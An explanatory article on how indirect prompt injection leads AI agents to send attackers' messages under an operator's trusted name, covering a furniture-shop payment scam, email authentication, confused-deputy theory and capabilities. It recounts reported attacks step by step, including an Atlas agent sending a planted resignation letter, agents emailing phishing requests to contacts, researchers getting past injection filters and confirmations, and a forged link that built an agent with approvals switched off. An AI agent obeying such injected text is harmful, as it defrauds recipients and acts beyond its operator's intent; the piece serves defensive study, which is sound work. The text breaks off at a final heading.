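# How AI agents are tricked into sending attackers' messages under trusted names

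## What does it mean for an agent to relay a stranger's message?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending an email or publishing a post. Its operator, whoever runs it, gives it an account and a name to act under, and recipients mostly see only that name. An agent relays a stranger's message when it sends the stranger's content to someone under the operator's identity without the operator intending it. The recipient then trusts the content as much as they trust the operator.

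Suppose a shop sells furniture online and runs an agent to answer its support mail. The agent can read the support inbox, look up orders and send email from the shop's real support address. A stranger sends an email that looks like a question about a late delivery but includes text meant to steer the agent. After reading it, the agent emails a customer who has an unpaid order, telling her that the shop has changed banks and asking her to pay the balance into a new account, which belongs to the stranger. The agent's email includes her correct order number, which the agent looked up.

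Four parties have a part in this notice. The stranger is the author of its content, the agent composed and sent it, the shop is the operator, and the customer is the recipient. If someone asked the customer who had written to her, she would name the shop. She has never heard of the stranger and may not know that the shop uses an agent at all. Nor is she being careless: the notice came from the right address and mentions a purchase that only she and the shop should know about. (Often there is also a provider, the company that supplies the model or the agent service, and she sees nothing of that company either.)

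### How an email comes to work as an instruction

A language model produces only text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. When the model writes a request to send an email, with a recipient, a subject and a body, the software logs in to the shop's mail service with the credentials the shop supplied and passes on the request. The mail service can check the credentials but not why the model produced the request. The same is true of other outbound actions, which are any actions that reach a party outside the agent, such as a post, a form submission, a package upload or a web request.

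The stranger uses indirect prompt injection, which doesn't require logging in to anything. They place instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from a principal, a person whose instructions it should follow (normally the operator or an authorised user). *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat and other systems, when most work assumed that only the person typing the prompt could be an attacker. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker doesn't need access to the channel between user and agent, only a place to put content that the agent will later retrieve, such as a web page, a document or a database record. The shop's support inbox is one of the easiest places to use, because the shop wants strangers to write to it.

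*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the attack as external content gaining influence over an agent although the content's source has "no legitimate authority" to direct the agent. The typical case in the paper involves a user with an honest task, the agent, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task. Relaying a message adds a fourth party, the recipient, and in the furniture case it is the recipient who loses money.

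The weakness lies in how a model receives its input. The shop's standing instructions, the stranger's email and the results of the order lookup all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (small units of text), and the model predicts the next token. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. An attacker can sometimes get a database to run a command by typing it into a web form, which is called SQL injection. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine never runs the data. A model's input has no such separation. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely, and calls models "inherently confusable", after the confused deputy, a program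 induced to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

Telephone networks once had a similar fault. They carried voices and switching commands on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that the fault persisted until a redesign moved the commands to a separate channel.

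Developers label the parts of a model's input, marking some text as the user's words and some as the output of a tool, but these labels give limited protection. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes that measure how a model internally represents who is speaking. They found that injected text occupies the same representational space as the trusted role it imitates, so a command on a web page can pass for a user's request because it sounds like one, despite being labeled as tool output. The degree of this confusion, measured before the model had written anything, predicted whether an attack would succeed. Labels influence the model's prediction but don't strictly constrain it, unlike the separation inside a database, which the engine always enforces.

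### What the customer's mail server checks

An email has two sender addresses. Mail servers exchange one before the message itself, like a return address on an envelope, and the customer rarely sees it. The other is in the From line, which she does see. Email originally had no check on either address, but three standards now add some checks. All three use the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory where the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) can publish records.

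The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) applies to the envelope. The shop publishes a list of the machines that may send mail for its domain, and the receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on the list for the domain on the envelope. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) defines a pass as an explicit statement that the machine may send mail under that identity.

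DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature to email. The shop's mail service signs each outgoing message with a private key, and the receiving server fetches the matching public key from the signing domain's DNS records to check the signature. According to *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), a valid signature shows that the signing domain claims "some responsibility" for the message and that the signed content has not changed since it was signed. By design, it does not establish who wrote the message.

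Neither SPF nor DKIM ties its result to the From line, so a swindler can pass both with their own domain and still put the shop's address there. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, May 2026) defines the current version of a protocol that closes this gap. Under DMARC, a message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeded for a domain that matches the one in the From line. Domain owners can require an exact match or accept any two names under the same organisation's domain, and nearly all of them find the looser option sufficient. They can also ask receiving servers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

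If the shop has set up all three, a forged notice and a relayed one fare quite differently:

| Check | Notice that the stranger forges from their own server | Notice that the shop's agent sends |
|---|---|---|
| SPF: may this machine send for the envelope's domain? | Passes only with the stranger's own domain on the envelope | Passes for the shop's domain |
| DKIM: does the signature fit the signing domain's key? | Passes only for the stranger's own domain | Passes for the shop's domain |
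| DMARC: does a domain that passed match the From line? | Fails | Passes |

All the checks worked correctly here. The shop did authorise that mail service to use its domain, the shop's key did make the signature, and the From line is accurate. But the shop has never seen the notice. Herr and Levine state explicitly that a pass carries no "value assertion" about the message, and they exclude from the standard's scope both content analysis and the authentication of anything smaller than a domain. The checks therefore don't cover the part of the address before the @, so the receiving server cannot tell from the results whether the agent sent the notice or the shop's owner typed it by hand.

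A DMARC pass can even help the fraud. Receiving organisations use DMARC results to judge a domain's reputation, assuming that the owner authorised whatever passes. Years of genuine receipts from the shop may therefore help the fraudulent notice get past a spam filter, and any customer complaints will count against the shop.

### Theft, forgery and willing spammers

Indirect prompt injection can also be used to steal data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a malicious email leads an agent to forward confidential messages to the attacker. The attack enters the same way as in the furniture case, but here the agent sends the operator's secrets to the attacker rather than the attacker's words to somebody who trusts the operator. A defence can therefore stop theft without stopping relaying, or the reverse. If the shop let its agent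 write only to addresses in the customer database, an attacker outside that database could no longer receive stolen mail, but the payment notice would still go out because its victim is a customer.

An attacker can forge a message without an agent by putting the shop's address on mail that the shop's systems never sent. DMARC exists to expose this abuse. Other impostors register a domain that looks like the shop's, or put the shop's name in the display field beside a different address. Herr and Levine note that DMARC does not address either trick. A suspicious customer who reads the full address still has some chance of noticing them. But a relayed notice comes from the shop's real address, so checking the address would not help her.

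An operator who knowingly sends fraudulent mail through an agent is committing ordinary fraud with a new tool. The agent isn't relaying a stranger's message, because the operator intends the message to be sent. The customer can't distinguish the two cases, because the address, authentication results and wording could all be identical. The cases differ in what the operator intended, and any evidence of that would probably be in the operator's own records. A dishonest operator would also have an obvious reason to claim that a stranger had tricked the agent.

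### The open mail relays of the 1990s

Email had a similar problem with open relays. A mail relay is a server that accepts a message and forwards it towards its destination. This is a normal service for a company's own staff, but an open relay does it for anybody. *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (Lindberg, 1999) described the use of other people's servers as common practice among spammers. In its example, an American sender routes spam through an innocent Swedish server to recipients in the United States, which makes it extremely difficult to win damages. The server's owner lost computing resources and risked their reputation, and recipients could not block the spam without also blocking the owner's legitimate mail.

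Lindberg proposed that a server accept a message only if it handles the recipient's domain or the server's owner has authorised the connecting machine. The server should not consider the claimed sender address, since anyone can forge it. Later standards tied permission to users as well as machines. *Email Submission Operations* (Hutzler, Crocker and colleagues, 2007) required servers that accept new mail from users to authenticate them, and recommended that the server's operator be able to trace a message to the user who sent it. Under Gellens and Klensin's *Message Submission for Mail* (2011), such servers refuse unauthenticated users by default.

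Blocklists gave owners of open relays a selfish reason to comply. In 1997, the internet engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began listing network addresses that had sent them spam (Levine, 2010, *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*). Others set up their own lists, and an organisation could keep a separate sublist for open relays. A mail server that uses such a list looks up each machine that connects and rejects those that appear on it. A company that ran an open relay could therefore find that its own mail no longer reached other organisations, as HCL Software's *Understanding open relays* warns.

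Open relays nearly disappeared. *Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 2002) reports five rounds of tests for the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association. Each round took a random sample of 500 mail servers and tried, as an outsider, to send a message through them to an outside address. In January 1998, 51.8% of the servers delivered it. The share fell to 36.4% that July, 17.6% in July 1999 and 6.4% in January 2001, and in August 2002 only two of the 500 delivered it. A British series shows a similar decline. According to LinuxSecurity's *Open relay spam is dying out*, the testing firm NTA Monitor found 91% of corporate servers open in 1997 and 1% some years later. Software, norms and blocklists were all changing in the same years, so these figures cannot show which contributed most to the decline.

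Spam kept growing, however, and Hoffman concluded that its volume was unrelated to the number of open relays. The tests don't fully support this, because nobody knows how much spam there would have been with the relays still open, but closing them plainly did not stop the spammers. Lindberg had warned that they would find the last open servers or connect directly to each recipient's server at higher cost. Many did connect directly, and the industry anti-abuse group M3AAWG describes how they used hijacked home and office computers to do it, which also hid who they were.

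The old rule for mail servers does not stop an agent from relaying a stranger's message. In the furniture shop example, the shop's server correctly accepts the stranger's email because it is addressed to the shop, and correctly sends the notice because it comes from the agent, an authorised sender. The stranger's content passes from one message to the other inside the agent, where no mail server checks it. Lindberg wanted every server to add a trace line to the mail it handled so that investigators could follow spam back to its source, but the notice is a new message, so its trace lines begin at the shop.

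## Why is such an agent called a confused deputy?

The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its shared computers. A program used its legitimate permissions for someone who had none, without anyone breaking in. The furniture shop's agent does much the same when it sends the stranger's payment notice.

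### The compiler that overwrote the bill

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file, and the compiler would write debugging output to it.

Hardy's team had made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the team gave the compiler a special permission, the "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

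The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned the name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license and allowed the request. The compiler then wrote debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

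Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds something wrong with each. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the customer's directory, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse every file in SYSX either, because the programmers wrote the output code before that directory had a name, and somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file was added. The output code was correct when the programmers finished it and became wrong when the team later added the license for an unrelated purpose.

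He traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. Running the compiler gave it the customer's authority, and the license added authority over SYSX. The team meant the compiler to use the customer's authority for debugging output and the license for statistics, but the compiler had no way to tell the operating system which it was using. So the operating system allowed anything that either would permit.

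### Ambient authority and capabilities

Permission of this sort is called ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. The paper's practical example is Unix, where a program presents no particular credential when it asks to open a file. The request succeeds or fails according to the program's general permissions.

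The shop's agent has ambient authority over the shop's mail account, meaning that the same credentials accompany every request to send, whether the request comes from the owner's instructions or from a sentence in a stranger's email.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which authority to use. The compiler could then ask to open the billing file on the customer's authority alone, and the operating system would refuse. This worked for two hats, but some applications soon needed more, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file were also growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them out, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

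He came to favour capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that a program can't forge and that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file from the start, and a customer who wants debugging output gives it a capability for the output file instead of typing a file name. Since the customer has no capability for the billing file, they can't direct the output there. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority", meaning that a person can't point a program at something without also having the right to use it. Hardy's company built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. He reports that the company's capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones that kept a list of permitted users for each file, because capabilities made many separate mechanisms unnecessary.

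### Whose permission should the check look at?

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn Hardy's case into a condition for agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (a, b) is in R when a may access b. An agent is a confused deputy when an authenticated user starts a task, the agent accesses some target during it, and

(user, target) ∉ R while (agent, target) ∈ R.

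In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the human resources database, but the agent is, and it answers. Hardy's compiler also fits the definition, with the customer as the user and the billing file as the target. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a similar definition but explicitly requires that the deputy act as a consequence of the user's request. Under that requirement, an agent that compiles a salary report for the directors every Friday doesn't become a confused deputy just because an employee asked for one on Thursday.

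Relaying often doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the owner of the furniture shop starts the agent each morning and tells it to deal with the inbox. She is the authenticated user, and she is allowed to send email from the shop's address. The pair (owner, shop's mail account) is in R, so by this definition there is no confused deputy, and a program that compared her permissions with the agent's would find nothing wrong with the fraudulent notice. The stranger isn't allowed to send mail as the shop, but the condition covers only authenticated users, and the stranger hasn't logged in to anything.

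Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection separately, using two functions. Instruction attribution identifies which of the agent's inputs acted as instructions for a given action, and source attribution traces each of those inputs to where it came from. An injection has occurred when at least one of those sources is unauthenticated and the action does not serve the user's task. For a relay, the check therefore has to establish whose instruction caused the action, which can't be determined from the logged-in user's permissions.

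The clause about serving the task is needed because agents often ought to follow a stranger's text. Someone who asks an agent to cook from an online recipe wants it to follow the instruction to bake at 350°F. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for the ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains text telling the agent to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues count the purchase as a violation even though it serves the user's task, since only the user should choose the card. Yet their combined formula for a secure action accepts an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so it would allow the purchase.

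The shop's payment notice could get through the same gap. An email to a customer about an unpaid order looks like the shop's ordinary business, and only the account number is wrong. A useful check would have to cover where the account number came from as well as what prompted the email.

Nobody can yet answer such questions reliably for a language model. Siu and colleagues describe instruction attribution as an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Existing methods, which examine a model's attention or estimate how much each input influenced the output, give only rough approximations. Siu and colleagues also concede that their definition treats an input as either an instruction or not, although influence comes in degrees. The owner's standing orders, the stranger's email and the order record all shape an ordinary reply to some extent.

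### A valid credential at every step

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) follow an attack through several agents. A user asks an orchestrator, an agent that plans work and passes parts of it to other agents, to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message in the inbox contains a stranger's instruction to do something else, such as forward data or make a payment. The orchestrator passes this instruction to a finance agent but drops the restriction that the job was only to read. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and calls a service, such as a bank's payment system, which authenticates the caller and carries out the request.

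Each step looked legitimate on its own. The agent that read the inbox had permission to do so, the finance agent got its task from the orchestrator as usual, and the payment system received a valid credential from a known caller. The user had asked only for a summary, and the idea of paying came from an email. Those two facts would have exposed the fraud, but the first was lost in the handoff between the agents, and the second never reached the payment system.

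Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping separate records of who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from, and checking both when an agent calls a tool. Ordinary credentials show roughly who passed on authority, but not where content came from. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, can give an agent a permission such as "email.send", which doesn't specify the recipient, the limits on what the message may contain or the task it is for.

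The formal condition fits the invoice case only when applied to the right parties. The user may well have the right to pay invoices, so comparing her permissions with the finance agent's reveals nothing. The orchestrator, however, had permission only to read for this task. If it counts as the requester, the case matches Hardy's pattern, because the finance agent used its own permission to make a payment that the orchestrator was not allowed to make. Siu and colleagues leave delegation between agents largely outside their framework.

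*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a version of the problem in which an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as properly authorised. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially susceptible because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. In a variant, the agent without the permission configures and launches a new agent to take the forbidden action.

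They propose narrowing the authority at each handoff and checking again at every privileged action, instead of once at the start. They also insist that nobody should treat an earlier agent's output as proof of authorisation. In the invoice case, a finance agent given only read-only authority with its task could not have paid.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also calls for each agent's authority to be cryptographically traceable to a grant by a human. Such a trail could expose an orchestrator that exceeded its grant. It would help the furniture shop much less, because the shop has only one agent and the owner did permit it to email customers. The trail from the fraudulent notice back to her would be complete and correct. *Proof-of-Continuity* similarly argues that possessing a token, a digital pass that programs present to one another, establishes what the holder may do, but not that a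 particular use carries on from what the requester was entitled to ask for.

### How far the comparison holds

Hardy's compiler followed fixed rules. The customer influenced it through a file name, typed in a place meant for file names, and a programmer could in principle have examined every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A programmer can't do this for an agent, because any sentence it reads may affect any of its actions, and the same email may trick it on one run and fail on the next. Surapani and colleagues also note these differences, and add that an agent's authority is spread over users, operators, other agents and services.

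Authors disagree about how much of the original idea still applies. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) finds that this still fits, since an agent serves both its human operator and whatever text or tool description it last retrieved. *Silent Egress* (2026) says the uncertainty has shifted from which principal the deputy is serving to what the principal intended. The two-masters description is a little misleading when an agent relays an attacker's message. Tymshare's customer was a legitimate user who lent the compiler some of their own authority, whereas the stranger's email gives the shop's agent no authority beyond what it has from the shop.

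The word "confused" arguably suits agents better than it suited the compiler. In a mailing-list exchange that Karp began (*Confused deputy*, 2026), Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, remarks that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". The compiler wasn't mistaken about anything, but a language model can be mistaken about who is speaking, which is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

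### Would capabilities stop a relay?

Capabilities would stop some of these attacks. Suppose that for each incoming email, the shop gave its agent a capability to reply only to the sender. The stranger could no longer get the agent to write to the customer with the unpaid order, because the stranger has no capability for her address to give the agent.

Now suppose the agent is handling this customer's own delivery and properly holds a capability to write to her. It reads a delivery note in which a stranger has planted text about a new bank account. The capability restricts whom the agent can write to but not what it writes, so the agent sends her the false notice without exceeding its permissions. Surapani and colleagues note that a broader capability, covering a whole email service, would not restrict the recipient either.

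Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved a general version of this limit before anyone built such agents. They model programs that write values to protected locations, and define a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for each protected location, the attacker either can't affect the value that ends up there or could have written that value there directly.

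Hardy's compiler fails this test, and capabilities fix it, because the attacker has to supply the location. But capabilities don't prevent what the paper calls a value attack, in which the program already holds the capability for the protected location and copies something the attacker wrote into it. They also don't prevent a subtler case in which the attacker's input only decides which of two fixed values the program writes. An agent restricted to two approved template emails would be in that position if a stranger's text could determine which one it sent.

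Capabilities do stop every attack in the model if the privileged program never holds a capability for anything the attacker wants to overwrite but can't reach alone. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes. Under the same restriction, the furniture shop's agent couldn't send mail as the shop.

Provenance tracking does work throughout their model. The system labels every value with the least trusted source that influenced it, even if that source only affected which branch of the program ran, and refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected location. It also halts some harmless programs. A strict version would severely limit a support agent, since the email it is answering influences every reply. The model therefore allows exceptions that the programmer marks as deliberate. In the compiler example, a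 customer's program may legitimately affect the size of that customer's bill. Similarly, a shop would have to decide that a stranger's question may shape the reply to that stranger, but may not supply the bank details in anyone's payment notice.

The quarrel over capabilities is partly about what counts as a confused deputy. Karp defines it as a program that uses its permissions on a resource "designated by somebody else". This covers the compiler but not the poisoned delivery note, where the stranger designated nothing and only affected the wording. Even under this narrow definition, capabilities don't guarantee protection. William Leslie points out in the same exchange that a programmer can put a deputy's capabilities in a table and let the client choose among them. An agent comes close to that design if it holds a capability for every customer and its choice of customer depends on what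 it has read. Miller thinks a deputy is safe from the attack if it designates resources only through capabilities, but he calls this a severe restriction that many normal programs won't satisfy.

In the writing about agents, *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) makes the most confident case for the classical remedy. It claims that its proposed framework eliminates the vulnerability by replacing ambient authority with capabilities and least privilege (giving a program only the permissions its task needs). Its example is an email that tries to make an agent send confidential messages to the attacker's address. Capabilities suit that case because the attacker has to name a destination. The claim is much less convincing for a message that goes to the right person with the wrong contents.

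Surapani and colleagues also think that a strict capability discipline removes the confused deputy by design. But none of the frameworks they reviewed enforces it all the way from the user to the final service, and how to combine it with tasks given in ordinary language remains unexplored. Common agent software is even further behind. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three toolkits and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent has but not whether a particular call with its values is allowed.

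David C takes the opposite view. He argues that a programmer can fix a classical confused deputy but not a language model, so a language model may be a bad choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He still recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. This is similar to Tymshare's switching of hats. Under this rule, after reading the stranger's email, the shop's agent could do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't write to other customers as the shop. It could still look up a customer's order when that customer wrote in, if the shop could tell who had really sent the email.

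## How does text that an agent reads become a message that it sends?

Five things have to happen before the stranger's email to the furniture shop becomes a payment notice to the customer. The stranger sends the email, the agent reads it during ordinary work, the model treats part of it as an instruction, the model fills in a recipient and a message body, and the software sends the message with the shop's credentials.

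### Where the chain can break

An attacker can usually place text where an agent will read it easily enough. A shop, for example, can't close its support inbox to strangers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists email, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and social media posts among the places where an agent may encounter hostile instructions.

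The agent then has to read the text while it has access to something worth misusing. The shop's agent will almost certainly read an email addressed to the shop, but an agent will read a comment on social media only if somebody sends it to that thread. OpenAI advised users of Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, to keep the agent logged out of their accounts whenever a task allowed it. A logged-out agent can still read a malicious page, but it has no account to send from. Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas* objects that many of the tasks people want such an agent to do, like managing email, require a login.

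Next, the model has to treat the text as an instruction, which is more likely when the user's request is vague. An agent told only to summarise one sender's emails has no reason to send anything, but an agent told to do whatever the inbox requires has to learn from the emails what that is. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could simply put commands to AI agents into a Wikipedia article, but the most effective ones now resemble the social engineering used on people. One example from 2025 imitated a colleague's follow-up about a company restructuring and assured the assistant that it had authorisation. In OpenAI's tests with one particular user request, it worked half the time. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss such messages, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

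The model must also produce a message that serves the attacker. The shop's agent can look up the customer's details for the stranger, but it may pick the wrong person or leave out the new account number when it rewords the text.

Finally, the software has to accept the request, which a fixed limit or a person can still block. OpenAI designed Atlas to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for agents, found in its own tests that Atlas sometimes asked before opening a link in a message and sometimes opened it without asking. People who see many such requests also start approving them by habit. Because the attacker's text influences what the agent writes, it may also influence how the agent describes the action to the person approving it.

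OpenAI describes the chain using two terms from software security. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the shop, the source is the support inbox and the sink is the email tool. Because an attacker needs both, the shop can limit the damage at the email tool even if it can't recognise every malicious email.

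### The resignation letter

In December 2025, OpenAI published a demonstration of the full attack on its Atlas agent. An email planted in a user's inbox told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, it opened the latest unread email, which was the planted one, and sent the resignation letter instead. The agent was already in the mailbox to write a message for the user, so the attacker only had to change the content and recipient.

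A language model, rather than a person, devised this attack. OpenAI had trained the model to find prompt injections by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever succeeds. The attacking model drafts an injection and submits it to a simulator, which runs the target agent against it and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model reads the trace, revises the draft and tries again, repeating this several times before it settles on a final version. The trace provides much more information than a pass or fail result would. It also gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

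OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its attacker because a harmful task, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer, can take many steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it worked. OpenAI reports that the trained attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

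After training the agent to ignore the attacks it had found, OpenAI released the retrained model to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. In the second half of the demonstration, the updated agent reads the planted email and detects the injection attempt. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI had used this same attack to harden the agent. The size of the improvement is unknown because the post gives no success rates from before or after the update.

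OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes firm guarantees difficult. The company aims to find attacks before outsiders do and make them harder to carry out. In July 2026, it described a later automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it had trained through self-play, where models improve by competing with one another. SiliconANGLE covers this in *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026).

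### From a Reddit post to a phishing email

An attacker can also start outside the victim's inbox. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (February 2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this on two commercial agents: MultiOn, a web agent, and Anthropic's Computer Use, which operates a whole computer. MultiOn went offline before the team began counting successes, so the figures below are for Computer Use.

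The attack began when the agent searched a trusted platform, such as Google or Reddit, for something its user wanted. It found a post by the attacker that led it to the attacker's own website, which contained the harmful instructions. Keeping those instructions off Reddit made moderators less likely to notice and remove the post.

In the email experiment, the website supplied a finished message in which the user appeared to ask a parent for help. One version asked for money through the payment app Venmo, and the other for credit card details. The site told the agent to send the email to a contact such as "Mom", and the agent searched the user's Gmail contacts for her. The team ran each version five times, and the agent sent the email in all ten trials.

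These trials began with the agent already on the attacker's post, so they don't measure how often an agent would find such a post by itself. The team avoided busy pages and popular search terms because real users might have encountered the attack there. Computer Use didn't let users log in to Gmail beforehand, so the team put the account's credentials in the agent's standing instructions and the agent logged in with them.

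In a separate experiment on stealing card numbers, Li and colleagues tested whether it mattered that the agent reached the malicious site through Reddit. The agent gave away the card details in all ten trials when it followed a Reddit post to the site, but the attack failed in all ten trials when the team gave it the site's address directly. They conclude that the attack depended on the agent's implicit trust in established platforms.

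Reddit's reputation may have made the difference, but the comparison changed two things at once. The Reddit post contained an instruction to the agent as well as a link, so removing the post also removed the instruction. Putting the same post on an unknown website would have tested the effect of reputation alone. The team also found that the plainest posts, with no images and hardly any justification for visiting the site, worked best. This suggests that the instruction itself accounted for much of the attack's success.

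### Later browser agents

Later agents have more defences, but researchers have still got them to send strangers' messages. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, published in August 2026, describes an attack similar to the 2025 one. The researchers planted a comment under a post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment led Atlas to the researchers' website. Atlas then opened WhatsApp in the browser, read the user's contact list and sent a phishing message to everyone on it.

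This took much more effort than the Reddit attack. Atlas recognised a plain page of instructions as suspicious and refused to continue, although a similar page had worked against Perplexity's browser, Comet. The researchers had to get past several checks, including a filter for prompt injections and a request for confirmation. All of these relied on a model to judge whether something looked wrong. The one limit they couldn't break was written into Atlas's code and prevented the agent from pressing Amazon's final purchase button. Atlas instead asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and Rufus did so as if the customer had asked.

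Zenity Labs reported the attacks on 11 January 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the update that followed the resignation letter. Zenity Labs says there is no patch because the browser's whole purpose is to read web content and act on it. Antipov (2026) writes in the Russian news report *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* that OpenAI confirmed it had later strengthened Atlas and extended the same measures to the browser features of the ChatGPT app. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI made the attack harder without removing its cause. Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, and OpenAI directed its users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

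Antipov reports that Atlas had the most safeguards of any browser Zenity tested, and that products from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity were more vulnerable. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes an attack on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, in which a user's request to summarise recent emails exposed the agent to hidden instructions and ended with the theft of the inbox. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) recounts University of Washington tests from early 2026, in which an injection on one page could make four of seven agentic browsers read data from another site. The tests did not cover sending messages. Zenity's results are demonstrations, so they don't show how often such attacks fail. Measuring that requires controlled tests, which are covered later.

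### A link that built its own agent

Zenity Labs also found an attack, which it called AgentForger, that creates a new agent working for the attacker from the start. It targeted OpenAI's Workspace Agents, a service in which a builder program sets up agents from employees' plain-language descriptions. These agents can connect to email, Slack, Teams and file storage, and can run on a schedule.

The attacker sent an employee a link to the real ChatGPT website. The link's address contained instructions for what the agent builder should make, and when the employee clicked, the page submitted them as if the employee had typed them. The employee had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents and have already connected at least one app, but Zenity Labs found that they didn't have to do anything after the click. The builder created an agent, attached the connected apps, switched off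 the approval requests for Outlook, published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes.

From then on, the agent checked the employee's inbox for emails from the attacker, followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results. In one test by Zenity Labs, it used the employee's account to send colleagues a Teams message asking them to confirm their login on a fake Microsoft page. The researchers also tested phishing over Slack, a request to approve a transfer of $242,500, and a calendar invitation that included an attendee the attacker controlled.

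In the AgentForger attack, the website itself submitted the attacker's text as the user's command, so the attack didn't depend on a model mistaking a stranger's text for an instruction. Nothing indicated to the builder that the text came from anyone but the user. This is a version of cross-site request forgery, an old attack on websites in which a link or page makes a logged-in person's browser send a request that the person never intended. The attack usually forges a single request, such as a password change, but this version created an agent that kept accepting instructions.

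The flaw was in ordinary software, so OpenAI could fix it in a way that wasn't possible for the attacks on Atlas. According to Zenity Labs' *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity also identifies a second cause, which is that the builder let the same text that requested an agent turn off the agent's approvals. OpenAI's fix doesn't by itself change that.

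### Secrets in public comments

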